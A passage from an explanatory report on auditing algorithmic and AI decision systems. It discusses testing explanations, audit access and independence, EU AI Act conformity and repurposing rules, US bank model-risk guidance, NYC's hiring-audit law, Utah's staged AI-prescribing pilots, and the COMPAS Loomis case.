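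*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people trust the AI more, even an explanation with no useful content, would have improved their accuracy. Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual explanations or one of two kinds of attribution. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is a reason to consider counterfactuals for refusal letters, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with them. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

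A good trial should include bad explanations as well as bad predictions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation so that each appeared with another factor's contribution, then gave the result to clinicians without telling them it had been altered. The test covered only ten cases, too few for firm conclusions, but its design is easy to copy.

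The lender could give its officers 200 old applications, with errors in 40 of the predictions. A third of the officers would see only the prediction, a third would also see the real explanation, and a third would see the prediction with a shuffled explanation. If the real explanation doesn't help officers find more of the 40 errors than the prediction alone, it isn't improving their oversight. If officers are as confident with the shuffled explanation as with the real one, they probably aren't reading it or can't tell when it is wrong.

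### Which tests each use requires

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, recommends reporting at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with any known weaknesses that apply. This is a reasonable minimum for choosing a method. But a lender also needs tests that match each use, such as a trial to see whether loan officers understand what is on their screens, which a deletion test won't show, and a separate test of whether refusal letters are accurate.

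| Use of the explanation | Tests it should pass |
|---|---|
| Stating the main reasons in a refusal letter | Replacing the named facts changes the prediction more than replacing others, and in the stated direction. The method and reference group are the same for every applicant. The final text matches the attributions. |
| Telling an applicant what would have changed the decision | The model approves the changed application, and the changes are ones she could realistically make. |
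| Helping a loan officer or doctor judge an output | People make better decisions with it than with the output alone, including when the AI is wrong. |
| Helping a fraud analyst lift mistaken blocks | As for the loan officer, and under realistic time pressure. |
| Finding faults in an image model | The map changes when engineers randomise the weights or labels, and covering the highlighted area changes the output. |
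| Looking for discrimination | No test of the explanation is enough. The examiner has to test the decisions directly. |
| Learning why people default | Different methods and equally accurate models agree, and evidence from outside the models supports the conclusion. |
| Relying on a language model's stated reasons | Changing the facts it cites changes its answer, and changing facts it doesn't mention leaves the answer alone. |

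## Auditing to the depth the use requires

A lender could send an accurate letter to everyone it refuses and still be refusing the wrong people. To find out, someone has to audit the decisions themselves: set the criteria, choose an auditor, get access to the system, test it, report the results, and repeat the audit when something changes. For software that sorts application forms, one engineer might do this in an afternoon. For the default model, it could take several people months, because its mistakes harm applicants more and are harder to notice.

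### Fixing the criteria

The declared purpose shows an auditor what to test, but not what counts as failing. To audit a model meant to "estimate default risk for adults applying for personal loans", she needs statements that the results could contradict. For example, no more than 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 5–10% should default, and this should also hold among borrowers with less than two years of credit history. She should set these limits before seeing any results, so that the lender can't find that 14% defaulted and then decide that 15% is acceptable.

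An audit of a system that sorts forms may need only one criterion, such as sending 98% of forms to the right team. Average accuracy is not enough for auditing a loan model, because a model that is right about 95% of applicants could be wrong about nearly everyone in a group that makes up 5% of them.

If the criteria come from a law, someone has to translate them into tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into smaller ones and matches them with concrete verification activities. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does something similar for Local Law 144, New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. The law requires a statistical comparison of groups, and the framework adds criteria for governance and risk assessment, which it treats as prerequisites for a rigorous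 comparison. This makes sense because selection rates mean little without reliable records of who applied.

### Choosing the auditor

The engineer who built the form sorter can check it himself, because if he misses a fault, the car loan team will complain by the next morning that it is receiving mortgage forms. Refused applicants can't correct a careless audit this way, so the lender's auditor should be someone who didn't build the model and doesn't benefit from its launch. If the lender itself has an interest in the answer, as it does when the audit concerns discrimination, the auditor should come from outside the company.

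An outside auditor can still have reasons to please the client. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to Local Law 144, the law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. But the employer hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. For high-stakes uses, a regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or requiring companies to change them every few years.

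### What different kinds of access reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access lets her examine the model's inner workings, such as its weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how people built and use the system, including code, documentation, data and the results of internal tests.

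An auditor can learn a lot about the lender's model from its outputs alone. She can raise an invented applicant's debts and check that the predicted risk doesn't fall. If she also has the lender's loan records, she can compare predictions with repayments. The model takes only three inputs, so a computer could try all 52,000 combinations of 100 debt ratios, 13 counts of missed payments and 40 lengths of credit history. If the model took 600 inputs, she could test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and might never try one that produces an absurd prediction.

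Even 52,000 queries wouldn't reveal that the application form stores a blank credit history as a zero, because this error happens before the data reach the model. She could find it in the documents that describe how the lender prepares its data. Documents can also show whether the training data included recent arrivals to the country. Logs can show how the lender uses the predictions. If they record that officers confirmed 99 of every 100 refusals, most of them within a minute, the promised human review probably isn't working. But the audited company usually wrote the documents, so she should check their main claims against the data.

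Access to the model itself matters most when the model is too large to explore through queries. In a neural network, the auditor can use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, instead of guessing. She can also train a copy further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access, and that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used. The paper is mainly about the most advanced AI systems, however, and for the lender's small model, documents and logs would probably add more than the weights.

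### Testing, reporting and repeating

Sample size should depend on how rare and how harmful the error is. Suppose one in every 200 refused files contains a stranger's missed payments. An auditor who checks 50 files has about a 78% chance of finding no such error. If she checks 600, the chance falls to about 5%. Fifty forms would be enough for the sorter, because an error that affects one form in 200 does little damage.

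The lender has no record of which refusals were mistaken, but it could estimate how common they are by lending to a small random sample of people just above the cut-off. Some of these loans would default, but that cost is reasonable if the lender uses the model to decide tens of thousands of applications a year.

An internal note is enough to report on the form sorter. A report on the default model should state the criteria, the access the auditor had, every test she ran (including those the model failed), and who must fix each fault and by when. It should also go to someone who can stop the lender from using the model. Applicants could get a shorter version, since few of them would read the full report.

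Audits also go out of date. A model that worked last year may do badly after a recession, a change in the cut-off, or an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants. The lender could monitor defaults monthly and repeat the full audit every year or after any such change, whereas the form sorter could go without another audit until the forms change.

### What the AI Act makes auditable

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to produce much of the evidence an auditor needs. For the lender's model, these duties start in December 2027. The provider must run a quality management system and write technical documentation covering the AI system's purpose, design, data and testing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the documentation should enable authorities and outside assessors to judge whether the AI system complies.

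The system must also record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Most defaults on a five-year loan come later than that, and a lender that had deleted its predictions could not compare them with repayments, so the appropriate period for such a loan should be several years. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

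Before using the model, the lender must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the lender will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and the plan for handling problems and complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess credit or price life and health insurance. It generally doesn't cover private employers that use AI to reject job applicants, although the Act also classifies that use as high-risk and losing a job opportunity can hurt as much as being refused a loan.

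The lender must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment. An auditor can also check whether the lender kept the commitments it made there. If the lender wrote that officers would review every refusal, the auditor may be able to tell from the logs whether they did.

After selling the system, the provider must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. But a provider can report only what someone has noticed, and it may never see the lender's refusal rates. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes the nominal duty to monitor from how well the monitoring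 works in practice.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the assessment before sale, the monitoring afterwards and the rules on "substantial modifications" as one mechanism for regulating systems that change over time. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A firm that included monthly retraining of the default model in its original assessment could therefore retrain it without a new one. An auditor should check that the retraining stayed within the plan, because 12 small updates can add up to a very different model.

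Market surveillance authorities can get more access than most private auditors. Article 74 entitles them to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Examining the data before the code makes sense for the lender's model, because its most likely faults are in the data.

### When a provider may assess itself

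Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, but in most cases the provider may do it alone, through a procedure called *internal control*. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the provider must create and maintain extensive technical documentation to demonstrate compliance. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and enters the system in the EU database.

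*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) predicts that the vast majority of Annex III systems will use internal control, because the Act requires outside assessment only for biometric systems such as face recognition. Even a biometrics provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, but most of those standards don't exist yet. For AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, the product laws determine the procedure. National authorities designate the outside assessors, called *notified bodies*, but as of early 2026 no member state had formally done so under the Act.

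According to the Act's recitals, outside assessment should be limited, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety. Requiring outside assessment of every hiring and lending system would probably create long queues, and an inexperienced certifier might miss faults that the provider's own engineers would notice. Authorities can also inspect a self-assessed system later and fine the provider.

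Still, the division doesn't fit the stakes very well. If a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place, the surgeon will probably see it and the hospital will investigate. A credit model can refuse reliable borrowers for years without anyone noticing. The Act therefore lets providers assess their own systems for some of the uses where errors are hardest for others to detect.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* argues that adding documentation to a process the provider controls doesn't necessarily provide independent verification. If the provider never tested the model on recent immigrants, another 50 pages about the tests it did run won't show how the model treats that group.

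Certificates can also give false reassurance. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assesses a facial emotion recognition system using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, but warns that this isn't the procedure the Act requires. It adds that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, concerns how an organisation is run and doesn't establish that a particular system complies. A lender shouldn't accept such a certificate from its software firm as evidence that the default model works.

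An outside assessment before sale would also have limits, because the assessor couldn't yet see whether the lender's officers read the files. For lending, self-assessment is defensible if authorities also regularly test a random sample of systems already in use, but it is too weak if they wait for complaints.

### How US banks set the depth of validation

US bank supervisors leave more of this decision to the banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), as the new guidance is titled, bases the depth of *validation*, the check on whether a model performs as expected, largely on how important the model is to the bank.

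The guidance calls this importance *materiality*. It depends on the model's purpose and its *exposure*, which is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the output. The bank might measure exposure by the size of a loan portfolio. Models for managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than others. A model also has *inherent risk* from its complexity, assumptions and data. The bank judges the overall risk by considering inherent risk and materiality together.

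Suppose a bank uses the default model for $4 billion of personal loans and another model to predict how many customers will visit each branch. For the branch model, it may be enough to put it on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it more important. The default model needs more rigorous validation, which has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness:* whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. If the model's theory is hard to evaluate, the bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
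- *Outcomes analysis:* whether predictions match what happened, such as how many borrowers with a predicted risk of 8% defaulted.
- *Ongoing monitoring:* whether the model still works when customers, products or markets change.

Banks generally do this before first using a model. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. The same principles apply to bought models, even when the seller keeps the code secret.

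Materiality measures a model's importance to the bank, which can differ from its importance to applicants. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Suppose the bank tries the default model on a small loan product and wrongly refuses 300 people. If each loan would have earned it $500, it loses $150,000, which is negligible for a bank with $50 billion in assets. But some of those people may have lost the chance to buy a car they needed for work. The bank could follow the guidance carefully and still validate this model lightly, unless it also considers the harm to applicants or the cost of breaking consumer law.

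The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also suit smaller banks with many complex models. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

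SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read the date of a new job from an applicant's letter and passes the date to a statistical scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model, even though a misread date could cause the bank to refuse the applicant. The bank's general risk management should still determine what controls to use for the language model. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

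Regulators understandably don't want to publish detailed advice that may be obsolete within a year. Until they publish it, a bank should probably audit the whole chain at the depth the loan decision requires, whatever kind of model handles each step.

### Local Law 144 in numbers

New York City specifies a particular calculation for bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* summarises the main rule of Local Law 144: an employer can't use such a tool unless the tool has been audited within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

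The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it selects 200 of 500 applicants in one group and 70 of 250 in another. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

28% / 40% = 0.70

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate. The second group would reach 0.80 if the tool selected 80 of its members instead of 70. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

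The ratio doesn't show how much evidence there is. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 applicants in one group and 7 of 25 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. With the original numbers, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 800 audits.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The lender in the running example refuses 40% of one ethnic group and 20% of another, so it approves 60% and 80%, a ratio of 0.75. If it refused only 4% and 2%, the ratio of approvals would be 0.98, and the lender would seem almost perfectly even-handed, although it would still refuse one group at twice the rate of the other. An auditor of a high-stakes system should therefore report the number of people and the rates for both outcomes, not just one ratio.

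Many hiring tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's metrics, argues that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose two groups have 100 candidates each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to the first group and the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, nobody from the second group gets an interview.

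An auditor could avoid this by comparing the groups at the score the employer uses as its cut-off. But according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or only part of it. Employers may also leave out historical data, such as certain time periods, if they disclose the omission.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they encountered. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit company that developed software for complying with the law, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest. Their concern about groups seems justified, because the law doesn't require figures for age. A tool that rejected nearly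 everyone over 55 could still have excellent impact ratios.

### Compliance and enforcement in New York

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another study, by Groves and colleagues, that found only 19 audits in the first six months.

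This doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may send notices by email. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because the law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives the score, so they can't tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

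Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private or stopped using the tools. The published audits therefore can't show how biased hiring software is across the city.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311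 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department relied on complaints, but a rejected candidate is unlikely to know that software ranked her, let alone that the employer should have audited it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A public register in which every employer had to state whether it uses such a tool, and why it thinks the law doesn't apply, would also give inspectors something to check without waiting for complaints.

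### What the change to Regulation B removes from a lending audit

A US lender now has less legal reason to calculate such ratios. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective July 2026. Before that, an auditor who found refusal rates of 40% and 20% would ask whether the model served a legitimate business need and whether another model could meet that need with a smaller gap. Lenders therefore had a reason to train and compare alternative models. If courts accept the bureau's interpretation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer gives them that reason.

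The law still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a substitute for ethnicity. Suppose the model refuses many recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. An auditor can measure the gap in refusal rates from outputs alone, but the outputs won't show whether the lender chose this input to predict default or to exclude immigrants. She needs design records and emails to determine that, and lenders are less willing to share them. The change makes the easier test of outcomes less relevant and leaves the test of intent, which requires more access.

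Other laws may still make the gap relevant. In 2015 the US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states have their own rules. A lender could also keep measuring the gap voluntarily. It generally can't ask about ethnicity on a personal loan application, so auditors usually estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the results less certain. Like New York's employers, the lender may worry that a written record of a large gap would help someone sue. Without a legal duty to measure the gap, some lenders will probably choose not to.

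### Loosening supervision in stages

Most of these audits assess a system at one moment. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 instead reduces supervision as evidence accumulates. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

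Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients, which would take it to the 600th, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* also describes it as the next 500 or so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription, but a more relaxed final stage, with monthly checks of at least 10% of cases. The office publishes its signed agreements, which should show which account is correct.

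The office also says that before the system can move to the next stage, physicians must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must not have missed any case that its rules required it to block or pass to a human. This is better than advancing after a fixed number of patients, which would let a system that treated 100 people badly reach the next stage. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, is stricter. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

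The state has already had to correct one such condition. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews common prescriptions, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medications, and only that group advances. This is sensible because 240 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets would be little evidence of how the AI handles asthma inhalers. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The state declined to suspend it because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

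An AI can agree with physicians and still be wrong. A busy physician who sees the AI's suggestion first may accept it without much thought, so a better test would have her write her own prescription before seeing the AI's. Rare harms may also not appear in a small sample. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing one in the first 100 and a 39% chance in the first 500. Nolla Health reports more than 96% agreement in real cases, but this figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

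The pilot reduces these risks by restricting how the AI is used. The AI can choose only from approved creams and similar treatments, and it must turn away or escalate children, pregnant patients and severe cases. After a severe reaction or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Many audit schemes lack such a rule. However, Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal permission. The system analyses photographs of patients' faces, so it probably doesn't qualify for the federal exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can check.

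A lender could copy the stages, but it shouldn't relax them equally for approvals and refusals. An acne patient can see within weeks whether a cream is working, and a lender eventually learns of a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but it gets no such evidence of a bad refusal. Once the model has performed well, the lender could therefore check only a sample of approvals, while officers continue to read every refused application before sending the letter.

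## When the actual use differs from the declared purpose

The main weakness of duties based on purpose is that the provider declares what a system is for, but other people decide how to use it. If a deployer uses the system for something else, the provider's tests and instructions may not be useful for the new purpose. COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticised, is a well-known case.

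### A corrections tool in a courtroom

The software company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Judges later began to see its scores at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether this violated a defendant's right to due process, meaning a fair legal procedure.

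Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that the judge received before sentencing included three COMPAS scores, and all three put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The report also warned that the scores weren't intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years of confinement and five of supervision.

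The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It allowed judges to consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. A score also can't be the determining factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

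The permitted uses are hard to separate from the prohibited ones. If a judge concludes, partly from the score, that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the main alternative is prison. The chief justice wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An outsider can't observe that difference, and a judge who has seen a high score may wrongly believe that it didn't affect the sentence. A court could test whether it did by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score.

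The change of purpose matters because a score that justifies one action may not justify another. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never been violent. That score may be a reason for a corrections officer to help him find a job, but it is a poor reason for a judge to give him a longer sentence, since being young and unemployed doesn't make his crime worse.

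### What Loomis could not learn

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). The court thought he had a fair opportunity to challenge the assessment, because he could correct wrong answers and argue that other information contradicted the scores. But Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how much each answer counted, and couldn't have shown, for example, that COMPAS gave old arrests too much weight.

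Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state argued that gender only determined which group COMPAS compared him with. The court accepted either use because it thought including gender made the scores more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's request to file a brief.

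The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use and to give the judge these warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
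- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

A judge can't do much with some of these warnings. A judge who learns that the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know how much to discount a particular score. Loomis's judge cited the scores even though the same report included a warning about their purpose.

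equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, now uses the ruling as sales material. Its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* states that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing", although it also quotes the condition that judges observe the limits. Under a law that treats sales material as evidence of purpose, as the EU's does, this page would help show that sentencing is now an intended purpose of COMPAS.

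### Misuse that a provider can foresee

The EU's AI Act has several rules for AI systems whose actual use differs from their declared purpose. Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, a lender with eight employees pays for a general chatbot to help write emails. A loan officer starts pasting in applicants' bank statements and asking whether each applicant is a good risk. The chatbot estimates one applicant's chance of default at about 20%, and the officer refuses the loan.

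The purpose-built model in the running example also gave 20%, but an auditor can compare its predictions with repayments. Nobody has tested whether one in five applicants defaults when the chatbot answers "20%".

Providers of high-risk systems must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art, as Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*. For example, a chatbot company can easily foresee that a busy loan officer will ask its chatbot about an applicant, and it could make the chatbot decline to estimate anyone's creditworthiness. However, the high-risk rules require the company to plan for this use only if the chatbot is already a high-risk system.

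### When the lender becomes the provider

Under *Article 25* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, even if it doesn't alter the software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The same would apply to a lender that wrote a standard prompt for assessing creditworthiness and ran every application through it, and the lender would need to carry out a conformity assessment.

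One officer's habit is harder to classify. CERRE describes recruiters who rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. It considers the law unclear here and notes that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. For the lender, a sensible threshold would be the point at which the officer asks the chatbot to judge the applicant instead of extracting information from her bank statement. It should also matter whether the managers know. A single question they never heard about hardly changes what the lender uses the chatbot for, but a daily routine they tolerate probably does.

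A different rule applies to a system that is already high-risk. Giving it a new purpose can count as a substantial modification, which also makes the deployer a provider. CERRE's example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants and then uses it to choose employees for promotion. Under EU law, using COMPAS for sentencing instead of corrections would probably raise the question of whether the change is a substantial modification.

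A small lender rarely knows enough about a chatbot to fulfil a provider's duties. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that ignores such a ban takes on all the provider's duties without this help, and probably can't fulfil them. This is a reasonable deterrent, but it protects applicants only if the lender knows the rule or an authority discovers what the lender's officer is doing.

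### Disclaimers and broad marketing

The chatbot company can't always shift responsibility to the lender through its terms of service. If those terms forbade credit decisions but the company's website featured a credit union that uses the chatbot to "review applications in minutes", the company would be the provider of a high-risk system, like the software firm with the misleading brochure.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines extends this to companies that never mention lending. If a company presents its chatbot as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of misuse, which places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. The two are compatible if misuse means crossing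 a limit that the provider has set. On that reading, a loan officer who uses a chatbot advertised with "Ask it anything" isn't misusing it, because the company has set no limit.

Assuming that the lender does use the chatbot to assess credit, the company's materials determine who the provider is.

| What the chatbot company's materials do | Provider of the high-risk system | What the lender can expect from the company |
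|---|---|---|
| Exclude high-risk uses clearly and everywhere | The lender | No help under the cooperation duty |
| Exclude them in the terms but advertise them | The chatbot company | Everything a provider owes a deployer, including instructions for use |
| Promote the chatbot for any task | The chatbot company | The same |
| Describe only a narrow use, such as writing emails, without forbidding others | The lender | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |

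General chatbots will rarely fit the last row, because they are marketed for many uses. The duty to cooperate will therefore seldom help someone who repurposes one. The chatbot company will either have excluded high-risk uses, which releases it from the duty, or be the provider itself. Most companies will presumably prefer to exclude high-risk uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could change this.

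### Who could explain the refusal

The lender owes the applicant an explanation in all four cases, because it made the decision. Article 86 applies even if the lender becomes the provider, because it is still the deployer. The GDPR also applies if the chatbot's answer largely determined the refusal. The SCHUFA judgment offers limited support for arguing that the chatbot company made the decision, because SCHUFA produced scores as its own business, whereas a company that runs a chatbot for a business customer normally processes the data on that customer's behalf.

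If the lender saved the conversation, it can tell the applicant which documents the officer pasted in, what she asked and what the chatbot answered. It can't explain how the chatbot arrived at 20%. The chatbot may list reasons, but these can leave out what influenced it. The lender could change one missed payment and ask again, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the lender would have to repeat the test many times to learn whether the missed payment affected the answer.

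The chatbot company couldn't do much better. Even if it has the model's weights, it can't read a reason off billions of numbers. This makes the applicant's situation worse than Loomis's in one respect. Northpointe knew how it calculated his score and could have told him, whereas nobody has a usable formula for the chatbot's answer. An honest letter from the lender would have to admit this:

> We asked a general-purpose chatbot to assess your bank statements. It estimated a 20% chance that you would not repay, and we refused your application mainly for that reason. We do not know how it arrived at this figure.

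This letter almost certainly wouldn't satisfy the CJEU, which requires a description of the procedure and principles actually applied. An Ohio lender would have a similar problem, because Regulation B requires specific reasons even though the US guidance on bank models leaves out generative AI. Neither lender should let a chatbot judge applicants, but both could still use one to extract facts for a scorecard.

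### Duties based on what a model can do

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was based on levels of risk. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, so the final Act regulates systems by their risks and these models by their capabilities. A *model* here is the trained network, and a *system* is the product that someone builds around it, such as a chatbot. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one that "displays significant generality", as quoted in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024).

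The developer of such a model can't list every use in advance, because the same model might run a chatbot, a recruiting tool and a video game. If the Act based duties only on purpose, a developer that declared no high-risk purpose might have none, although it is often the only party that can retrain the model or examine how it works.

Developers of general-purpose models must therefore write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations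 is easy to check but only roughly indicates what a model can do, since better training methods can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

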